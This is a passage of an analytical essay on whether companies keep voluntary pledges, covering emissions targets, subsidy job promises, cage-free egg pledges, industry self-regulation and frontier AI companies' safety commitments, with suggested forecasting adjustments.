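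The failures drew little public attention. The researchers found news coverage of three of the 88 failed firms and none of the disappearances. The twelve firms that issued press releases about their results had all succeeded. Of the 78 failed firms whose sustainability reports the researchers found, 26 acknowledged the miss, and only 16 did so plainly.

Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or the environmental scores that rating firms publish. Yet media sentiment and environmental scores had improved significantly when firms announced the same kind of target, though share prices had not reacted.

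This does not show that the public would forgive a failure it knew about. With only 88 failed firms, the study could also have missed a small effect. Of the three failures in the news, two made headlines, those at FedEx and Kraft Heinz. From the day before the article to ten days after it, FedEx's shares fell 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's fell 5.8%, after adjusting for the wider market. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. But these are only two large companies, and other news may have moved their shares.

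Attention in the years before the deadline looks more useful. Firms whose emissions received more press coverage between 2017 and 2019 met their targets more often and dropped them less often. Firms in countries with a freer press also missed or dropped their targets less often. Well-covered firms may differ in other ways, such as size, so the coverage may not be the cause.

### Michigan's front pages

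Few promises get more attention at the start than a subsidised factory announced on the front page of a state's largest newspaper. James Hohman, a researcher at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, which opposes such subsidies, went through every edition of the Detroit Free Press from 2000 to 2020 and found 41 front-page stories that announced jobs from subsidy deals. He then looked up the projects in the state's latest reports to see what became of them.

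The stories covered announcements of 123,060 jobs, and the state reported 10,889, or 9%. Companies reached the announced number in six of the stories and had no reported jobs in 21. Hohman left out deals to keep existing jobs and deals with Detroit's three big carmakers, because the state did not publish enough information to check them.

The 9% figure is too low to use as a base rate. Four of the stories covered overlapping groups of battery and electric-vehicle projects. Their announced jobs add up to 66,600, more than half of the total, but the study counts the jobs those projects created, 1,296, only once. Another story predicted that a new research institute would lead to 10,000 jobs across a whole industry in Michigan and Ohio. Without those five stories, the share of announced jobs that companies created rises to about 21%.

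The study also counts jobs as zero if the state no longer reports them. Whirlpool claimed tax credits for 552 jobs in 2013, more than the 400 in the headline, but it had agreed to give up those credits in return for a newer deal, so the study counts none of those jobs. It also counts none for Google and Toyota, which had once reported 224 and 360. Adding the last reported figures for all three companies still leaves the share below a quarter, compared with about half for ordinary state grants.

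Part of the remaining gap arises because announced job totals are harder to meet than contracted ones. A headline often gives the largest number anyone has mentioned, before the company has signed anything. IBM's 1,500 jobs included indirect ones at other businesses. Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, expected "at least 100 jobs with a potential for 400", and the study measured its 188 jobs against the 400. By the time a company signs a contract, it knows more about the project and may face a penalty for falling short, so it has good reason to agree to fewer jobs. Projects that collapse before signing don't appear in contract records.

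A contract sometimes requires more than the company promised publicly. The car-parts maker Grupo Antolin announced 430 jobs, later raised its commitment to 640 in return for more money, and created 631. That was well above the number it first announced, but it had to repay a little of the subsidy because it fell short of 640.

Publicity may not have caused any of these failures. Newspapers put the biggest projects on the front page, and those are often the most ambitious, as with the subsidies that listed companies publicise. But front-page attention clearly wasn't enough to make companies perform. Companies met the promised number in only one of the 28 stories published before 2012, compared with five of the 13 published later. All 41 stories were equally prominent, so something else must explain the improvement. The economy had recovered, and Michigan had replaced tax credits lasting up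 to 20 years with shorter deals, which gave companies less time to cut the jobs again.

### Whether companies fear exposure

Some companies in Texas paid lawyers to keep changed subsidy terms secret, so they evidently expected exposure to harm their reputations. But a company that fears exposure can either keep its promise or hide the failure, and hiding is often cheaper because a lawyer's letter costs far less than employing 100 workers the company doesn't need.

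Similarly, in the emissions study, firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often than firms elsewhere, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may see dropping a target as less damaging than missing it. They also offer another explanation, that firms' claims of success may be less reliable where no law requires disclosure.

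Admitting failure can also bring unwelcome publicity. Of the 26 firms that admitted in their own reports that they had failed, three appeared in the news for it, compared with none of the 62 failed firms that made no such admission. A company's communications director could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing, so an analyst should be more suspicious of a company that stops reporting than of one that admits it is behind.

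Customers can't punish a broken promise they haven't heard about. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, cites a survey in which 46% of one American grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a promise to sell only cage-free eggs. In another survey, 56% of the egg buyers who supported such a promise did not know whether their own store had made one.

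### Campaigners who kept count

Cage-free egg pledges are the best example of a promise that outsiders kept monitoring. More than 2,700 companies have pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens, many after pressure from campaigners. The Open Wing Alliance, a network of animal-welfare groups, reports each year on which companies have done so. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The figure covers 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*).

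That is a remarkable record for promises without a contract, but it slightly overstates how well companies did. It includes companies that finished late, and it counts companies rather than eggs, so a small restaurant chain has the same weight as a giant supermarket.

Companies did much worse at the next deadline. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 they had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier. More than 1,000 pledges were due in 2025. If the two counts cover roughly the same companies, they had kept only about a third of the pledges due that year. The companies that chose earlier deadlines may have had an easier job.

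Campaigners also track the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. Companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025. The commitment has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds that cost more to raise, and campaigners have spent less time on it. Tracking evidently does not guarantee that companies will keep a difficult promise.

Laws explain some of the success with eggs. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, note that the supermarket chain Kroger stopped selling caged eggs in the seven American states that required it to, but not in the others. The company, the pledge and the campaigners were the same everywhere, so this is good evidence that the law mattered more to Kroger than its reputation did. A law also stops rivals from undercutting Kroger with cheaper eggs. The Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, likewise attributes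 the growth of cage-free farming in the United States largely to state laws.

Laws don't explain everything, though. Amazon and Costco kept their pledges without limiting them to those seven states. Faunalytics also cites a study of 44 countries that linked each new pledge to a 0.035-percentage-point rise in the share of hens living cage-free, after controlling for legislation. Campaigns probably helped, but nobody has measured how much of the follow-through they caused. Bollard and Buckland work for Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns, and even they think the laggards' progress may be mainly due to state laws.

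The campaigners' clearest achievement is noticing when companies abandon their pledges, which companies can still do but can't count on hiding. Bollard and Buckland caught the supermarket chain Albertsons and the hotel group Marriott quietly removing their pledges to go completely cage-free. The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a later campaign page, lists Unilever among six companies "walking away from their cage-free commitments".

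### Unions, investors, politicians and newspapers

A union has a strong reason to keep watching a factory that its members' jobs depend on. Naftzger (2026) reports in *Automotive manufacturer Stellantis announces $800 million investment in idled Belvidere plant* that Stellantis closed its plant in Belvidere, Illinois, in 2023 and laid off more than 1,000 workers. In August 2026, the company raised its planned investment there from $600 million to $800 million. Governor JB Pritzker said the state had worked with the company and the United Auto Workers union for several years.

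Stellantis may still keep its promise after union pressure, but it hasn't yet. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, reports that the company had spent only $60 million and plans to start making Jeeps for sale there in 2029. In 2025 it estimated 3,300 jobs, but this time it mentioned two shifts and gave no total. The announcement doesn't show that the union caused the larger investment.

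The evidence on investors is just as weak. The shareholder proposals at FedEx and Kraft Heinz show that investors were paying attention, but not that either company then cut its emissions.

Kraft's promises to British MPs are a better example. The government had little power to enforce them, but Kraft knew that a parliamentary committee would be checking, and the company mostly kept its word. Press coverage usually comes too late to have that effect. GeekWire's count of T-Mobile's missing jobs came three years after the merger and did not prevent further cuts.

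### Signs that attention will last until the deadline

The most useful sign is a named group that tracks whether the company keeps its promise and will still care when the promise falls due. The group should have its own copy of the original promise and regularly publish results, even in years when the subject isn't in the news. The Humane League (2026) met this test by reporting on food manufacturers after their 2025 deadline. A governor who announced the deal is a poor substitute because he may have left office before the promise falls due.

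A fixed reporting date also helps. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier summary of their research, Lu, Kim and Jiang suggest that companies should announce emissions results on set dates, as they do with profits. Reporters could then plan their coverage, and a missing report would be newsworthy.

Finally, outsiders should be able to see the result without the company's help. A shopper can check whether every carton on a shelf is labelled cage-free, but cannot measure a manufacturer's emissions. A factory's headcount is partly visible, because neighbours can tell when a plant is empty but not when it is 100 workers short.

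A forecaster should not raise the estimated chance that a company will keep its promise because of a spectacular launch. If all three signs are present and the promise is fairly cheap to keep, adding about five percentage points seems reasonable, although no study has measured the effect. If all three are missing, the forecaster should assume that breaking the promise will do almost no harm to the company's reputation. There is then little reason to expect the company to keep a voluntary pledge unless it already wanted to do what it pledged.

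## Judging industry pledges made to avoid regulation

A company may keep a voluntary pledge, even without a contract or press scrutiny, if it expects that breaking the pledge would lead to a law. Whole industries make pledges for this reason, promising to cut pollution or sugar while the government delays regulation.

### How a threat produces a pledge

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled agreements in which a company cuts pollution voluntarily to avoid a law, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the simplest version, one company faces one regulator, and the two can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting for a law. The company gets more freedom to choose a cheap way to cut pollution, and the regulator gets a definite cut instead of a possible one. The size of the cut depends on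 how likely the law is.

If a law would cost an industry $100 million and the companies think it has a 60% chance of passing, waiting has an expected cost of $60 million, so they should accept any pledge that costs less. If they think the chance is 10%, they will spend at most $10 million on a pledge. So a government that probably can't pass a law can still get a pledge, but only a weak one.

The companies can repeat this calculation after they sign. If they still have $40 million of work to do and the chance of a law has dropped to 20%, finishing the work costs twice what they expect to lose by stopping. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how likely the law will be both on the day of the announcement and as the deadline approaches.

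Unlike a single company, an industry also faces what economists call free-riding, in which each company gains by leaving the effort to the others. Suppose ten equal companies share the $100 million cost of the law, and keeping the pledge costs each of them $4 million. If all ten keep it, there is no law. If none does, each faces a 60% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $6 million, which is more than the pledge costs. But if only one company breaks its word, the chance of a law might rise from zero to 6%. That company would save $4 million and add only $600,000 to its expected losses.

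Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding makes an agreement less likely. But it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must reach a joint target to avoid an emissions tax, and found that some companies still have a reason to take part while others free-ride.

These models assume the threat of regulation is real. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers the less hopeful possibility that governments turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has already made tougher measures impossible. If so, a pledge may be a sign that the companies face little risk of regulation.

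### A target that companies met a year early

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency invited more than 8,000 companies, and roughly 1,300 joined.

Joining the programme committed companies to very little. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports that the EPA did not require a numerical target from each company or penalise those that dropped out. It offered certificates and good publicity. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor relief for joining. Verification was stronger, because federal law already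 made companies report their emissions of these chemicals whether they joined or not.

In 1994, national emissions reached the goal of a 50% cut. The EPA reported that participants had cut their emissions by 51% and non-participants by 38%. Much of the cut would probably have happened anyway, since companies that had promised nothing cut their emissions by three-quarters as much. Measuring from 1988 also made the goal easier to reach, because the agency counted three years of cuts that companies had made before the programme existed.

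That leaves a gap of 13 percentage points, and researchers disagree about its cause. Companies that already planned to cut pollution had good reason to join, since members received a certificate. To account for this, Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities within 197 listed companies that had joined. Of the companies' 2,034 facilities, 126 had made their own commitment to the programme. Those facilities cut the target chemicals by 46.3% between 1991 and 1995, and the others by 42.8%. Once the researchers allowed for differences in size, location and the likelihood of signing up, committing made no significant difference.

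The other facilities in this test also belonged to companies that had promised to cut emissions, so the programme may have influenced them too. But when the researchers compared 8,583 facilities, including many whose parent companies had stayed out of the programme, they again found no effect.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from about 20,000 facilities. They compared changes in emissions at participating and non-participating companies, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that participation cut emissions by as much as 66% during the programme and by another 20–30% between its end and 2013. Participants also made deep cuts in hundreds of chemicals that the programme did not cover. The researchers think joining led companies to adopt cleaner methods that lasted. But the same pattern would appear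 if the companies that joined were already becoming cleaner in general.

Vidovic and Khanna list six earlier studies, three on each side of whether the programme reduced emissions. Without it, the country would still have reached a 50% cut if the sceptics are right, or about 38% if participants would have done only as well as non-participants. Either way, companies had other reasons to act. The public had just begun to see their emissions figures, and mandatory limits on many of the same chemicals were coming by the late 1990s.

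### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it did not say how far pollution should fall. One code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In theory the association could expel a company that persistently ignored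 the rules, but it had expelled nobody for this by the time King and Lenox published the best-known evaluation of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Because emissions depend on a plant's size and what it makes, they predicted each plant's emissions from both and measured how far above or below the prediction it was. Companies that joined Responsible Care were, on average, dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and they then improved more slowly.

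Members' slower improvement may not be real. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that members did no better than non-members. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2013 study that also found no reduction in pollution from membership.

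The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so it looked very successful when judged only by its own totals. An analyst without figures for non-members could easily have credited Responsible Care with the drop.

The American nuclear industry also regulates itself, and King and Lenox cite research describing its programme as highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore had a clear reason to fear a bad assessment. But the industry was also smaller and faced less competition, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference.

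### European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

The 1998 agreement between European carmakers and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is the clearest example of how the threat of regulation can strengthen a pledge. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. In 1997 the carmakers' association, ACEA, offered to reduce the average new car's emissions by 9.5% between 1995 and 2005. The Commission rejected this as "business as usual". In February 1998 it showed the companies ideas for a law that included financial penalties and sales bans. Three weeks later, ACEA offered a 25% cut by 2008, to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre.

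The companies and the product were the same, and the new deadline was only three years later, so most of the difference probably came from outside pressure, which the Kyoto climate conference of December 1997 had increased.

The target was exact, but it applied only to the average of all ACEA members' cars. For the 1997 offer, the companies had secretly agreed how much each type of manufacturer would cut. They had no such agreement in 1998, because makers of small cars refused to do more to compensate for makers of large ones. ACEA gave the Commission only combined figures for its members. A maker of large cars could leave the cuts to others, and if the industry missed its target, no company would have broken a promise of its own.

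The industry missed the target. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives ACEA's 2008 average as 153.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations had promised to reach 140 grams by 2009 and came closer, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

ACEA's members needed to cut an average of 3.8 grams a year to get from 178 grams in 1998 to 140 in 2008. The table combines Milor's figures for 1995 and 1998 with the European Commission's later ones.

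| Period | Average cut per year | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 2.8 grams | National pledges, then the threat of a European law |
| 1998–2000 | 3.8 grams | First years of the agreement |
| 2000–2004 | 2.2 grams | Carmakers met an easy interim target for 2003 |
| 2004–2006 | 0.5 grams | Failure became increasingly clear |
| 2006–2008 | 3.8 grams | The Commission announced a binding law in February 2007 |

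The carmakers' progress nearly stopped when no law was imminent and recovered once one was. This fits the theory that companies slow down when a threat fades, but the carmakers may instead have slowed because they had used up an easy method, selling more diesel cars. Diesels emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol cars, and their share of sales rose from 31% in 2000 to 48% in 2004 before levelling off. The industry's papers also show that companies still expected a quick legal response if they failed through bad faith, so they may not have felt safe.

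The recovery also had several causes. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by a campaign group, attributes the new fuel-saving models to the coming law, record oil prices and new car taxes in several countries. The economic crisis may have helped in 2008.

Nearly every large carmaker selling in Europe had signed a pledge, so researchers had no good comparison group. The best substitute is the trend in emissions before the pledges. An analyst in 1998 who ignored the pledges and assumed that emissions would keep falling by 2.8 grams a year would have predicted about 150 grams for 2008, much closer to the result than the promised 140.

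### What changed when the pledge became law

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the pledge with an average limit of 130 grams. Each manufacturer had its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and had to pay a charge if it missed that target. The rules took full effect in 2015. *The role of standards in reducing CO2 emissions of passenger cars* (Mock, 2018) reports that the industry's average was below the limit.

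Mock estimates that new cars' emissions on the road fell by only about 1% a year after the law, compared with 3.8% in the official laboratory tests, because carmakers exploited loopholes in the tests. That was still better than under the pledge, when new cars' emissions on the road did not fall at all between 2001 and 2008.

Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that fuel-saving technology improved twice as fast in official tests after the EU announced the law, but 70% of the extra improvement came from gaming the test. He estimates that the law cut real emissions by 5%, not the intended 18%. Fining companies individually made a difference, but it also gave them a reason to cheat, and the checks were too weak to stop them.

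A pledge should be compared with the law that politicians would actually pass, which lobbying can shape. Germany, whose carmakers sell heavy cars, lobbied for targets that were easier for heavier models. Reynaert estimates that setting the same target for every manufacturer would have cut real emissions by 11%.

### Calories in America and sugar in Britain

In the Healthy Weight Commitment, large American food companies pledged to sell fewer calories. Academic researchers checked the results using sales data. Between 2007 and 2012 the participants cut the calories they sold by 6.4 trillion, about six times the promised amount, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review. That was 78 fewer calories per person per day, compared with 11 fewer from companies outside the pledge.

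A second study from the same research group makes the pledge look much less impressive. The researchers used household purchases from 2000 to 2008 to project what families would have bought without the pledge, adjusting for the economy and changes in demand. Families bought more calories from participating brands than projected. Sales were already falling before the pledge, and the target was so low that the companies would probably have met it by continuing as they were.

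In Britain, the government agency Public Health England set voluntary targets for cutting sugar in food by 5% by 2018 and 20% by 2020. The government requested these cuts rather than the industry offering them, but the companies again faced no penalty. By 2018 average sugar content in five types of food had fallen by 5.2%, according to *The sugar content of foods in the UK by category and company*. It fell by 17% in yoghurt and hardly at all in chocolate. The companies had met the first target on average, but still had about three-quarters of the total cut to make in the last two years.

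Soft drinks did better, probably in part because the government introduced a levy on sugary drinks in 2018. *Assessing the healthiness of UK food companies’ product portfolios* examined the ten largest food and drink companies and found that healthy products rose from 44% of sales in 2015 to 51% in 2018, largely because of changes in drinks that the researchers think the levy caused. Without soft drinks, the healthy share fell from 7% to 6%. Replacing sugar is also easier in a drink than in a chocolate bar.

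### What the five programmes have in common

| Pledge | Specificity | Verification | Sanction | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Exact national target, none for each company | Emissions reports required by law | None | Limits on many of the chemicals coming anyway | Met early, but the effect of joining is disputed |
| Responsible Care | Management practices, no pollution target | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | General public pressure after Bhopal | Members did no better than non-members |
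| European carmakers | Exact industry average, none for each company | Official tests, with only combined results reported | None for a single company | Strong in 1998, renewed in 2007 | Missed by 13 grams |
| American calorie pledge | Exact joint total | Researchers using sales data | None | Unclear | Far exceeded, but no better than the earlier trend |
| British sugar targets | Exact cuts and dates | Researchers using sales and nutrition data | None | A levy on drinks but not on food | First target met on average, by about half of companies |

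How far a target goes beyond the existing trend seems to matter most. American food companies easily beat a target that required no extra effort, while the carmakers missed one that required them to improve faster than they already were. None of the five pledges provides undisputed evidence that signing made companies do better.

Exact numbers made failure visible, but they didn't stop free-riding when they applied only to the group. Sanctions on individual companies look more promising. Nuclear operators and, after 2009, carmakers had something to lose individually, and both industries have a better record than those that made voluntary pledges, even allowing for the gaming of the emissions test. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which describes King's later views, also stresses outside pressure and impartial checks.

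Comparing members with non-members may hide part of the effect of threatened regulation. A chemical company that never joined 33/50 still had to prepare for the coming air-pollution rules. If fear of regulation makes all companies improve, members will look no better than non-members even though the threat has worked.

Five programmes are too few to separate these influences, and researchers chose them partly because good data existed. Governments may also reserve strong threats for the hardest cases, as with harsh penalties in subsidy deals, so the threats could accompany broken pledges without causing them.

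### Adding the threat to a forecast

The first step in judging a pledge is to project the trend that existed before it forward to the deadline. If that trend alone would reach the target, a chance of success of about 75% seems reasonable. If the target needs much faster progress and no company has its own obligation, 20% is a better starting point. These figures are judgements based on a handful of cases, not measured base rates.

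A credible threat of regulation at the deadline might raise the lower figure to about 35%. The signs of one are a drafted law, either enough votes to pass it or an agency that can act without new legislation, and penalties that would apply to each company. A bill alone is weak evidence, since the advertisers missed their Do Not Track deadline despite Senator Rockefeller's bill.

The time a government would take to act after a failure also matters. The European carmakers promised in 1998 to reach 140 grams by 2008, but the binding limit did not fully apply until 2015. A company that doubted the industry would succeed could expect years without a fine, whether or not it did its share.

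A forecast about one company needs a different figure from a forecast about its industry. British food companies met their first sugar target on average, but 26 of the 50 leading companies missed the target for their own type of food, and ten were selling products with more sugar than before.

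## How AI companies have kept their safety commitments so far

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made voluntary safety pledges since 2023. In July of that year, the White House announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

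The signatories promised to test their models for dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

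The White House commitments originally covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed just behind the leader had no obligations under them (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The government offered no money for the commitments and set no penalties for breaking them. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered whether the commitments would help or block such regulations. They also suggested that the White House's support might ease companies' fear that sharing safety information would break competition law. President Biden made some reporting compulsory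 by executive order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any threat of federal regulation behind the commitments had therefore weakened within 18 months of their announcement.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described.

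The 16 companies averaged 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 39%.

| Commitment or part of one | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
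| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

The high scores took little effort. Companies want to advertise what their models can do. All 16 got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium the US government had set up. Many earned the labelling points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls from 52% to about 46%.

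The low scores are harder to interpret because the study measures only what companies disclose. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. Some of them may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and some hardly develop models at all. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The low score for rewarding outsiders is stronger evidence of inaction, since companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

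A point can also overstate how well a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child abuse. The 52% is therefore not the share of promises that companies kept, which could be higher or lower.

The study also does not show that the pledge changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 43% for those that joined in September 2023, but the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the original group's businesses better.

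A year after the announcement, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. He told Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Those at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor to copying themselves.

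Some of this has improved. By mid-2026 Meta's rewards covered catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

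Under the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But they could change their approach later, provided they announced the change and gave their reasons. A company could therefore weaken its framework without clearly breaking the commitments.

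The British and South Korean governments gave the signatories of the Seoul commitments publicity and threatened no penalty. Britain already had reason to doubt voluntary promises. At its own summit in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let the government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet done so. The British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

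The Future of Life Institute grades seven of the original 16 signatories, and their records on the framework vary.

| Company | Framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Already had one when they signed |
| Meta | Published in February 2025, a week before the summit |
| xAI | Published a draft as the summit opened, and the final version in August 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None by June 2026 |

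Four of the seven companies that the institute grades met the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but three of them already had one. Of the four that still had to write one, only Meta finished on time. The signatories as a group did better than this suggests, since several that the institute does not grade, including Amazon and Microsoft, also published theirs by the deadline. xAI also missed a second deadline, having promised in its draft to publish a final version within three months.

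Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the institute's approach penalises models with downloadable weights, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to a low grade, but it doesn't explain the missing document, since Mistral was already releasing such models when it promised to write one.

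The deadline probably helped persuade companies to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that the number had more than doubled in 2025. But the European Union was also preparing rules that year, and companies now publish frameworks partly because California, New York and the EU require them. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit these laws. A framework published now is therefore weak evidence that a company keeps voluntary promises.

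### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

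Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That definition is wider than the one OpenAI first used, because it could include filtering and monitoring its products, which the company would have to do anyway.

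The original promise looks exact but is almost impossible to check. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, and the company did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years. It could have given the team very little in 2024 and still reach the total by July 2027. OpenAI's computing power has grown so much that 20% of the 2023 amount would now be a small share of what it has. Fortune's reporting suggests that OpenAI fell behind at first, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has caught up.

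### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's test results and limitations. It published one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and it had tested the model beforehand.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model in question.

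The Seoul text calls for public reports on models' capabilities and limitations but sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a report published three weeks after the model's release complies. But people were using the model during those weeks, and calling the release experimental did not change the risks. The next such promise should require companies to publish the report on the day the public gets access.

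### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic checked its own compliance after a year and admitted several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company said the failures posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. These details come from Anthropic's version history (2026), which makes old and new terms easier for outsiders to compare than many subsidy agencies do.

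In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, into effect for the first time. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have failed the wider standard, but the timing gives them reason to ask.

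In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It also withdrew its unilateral promise to protect model weights against theft by the most capable states, and now recommends that protection for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still says the company cannot commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations.

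Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also argues that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that the American government has moved slowly on safety, and that one company may be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months.

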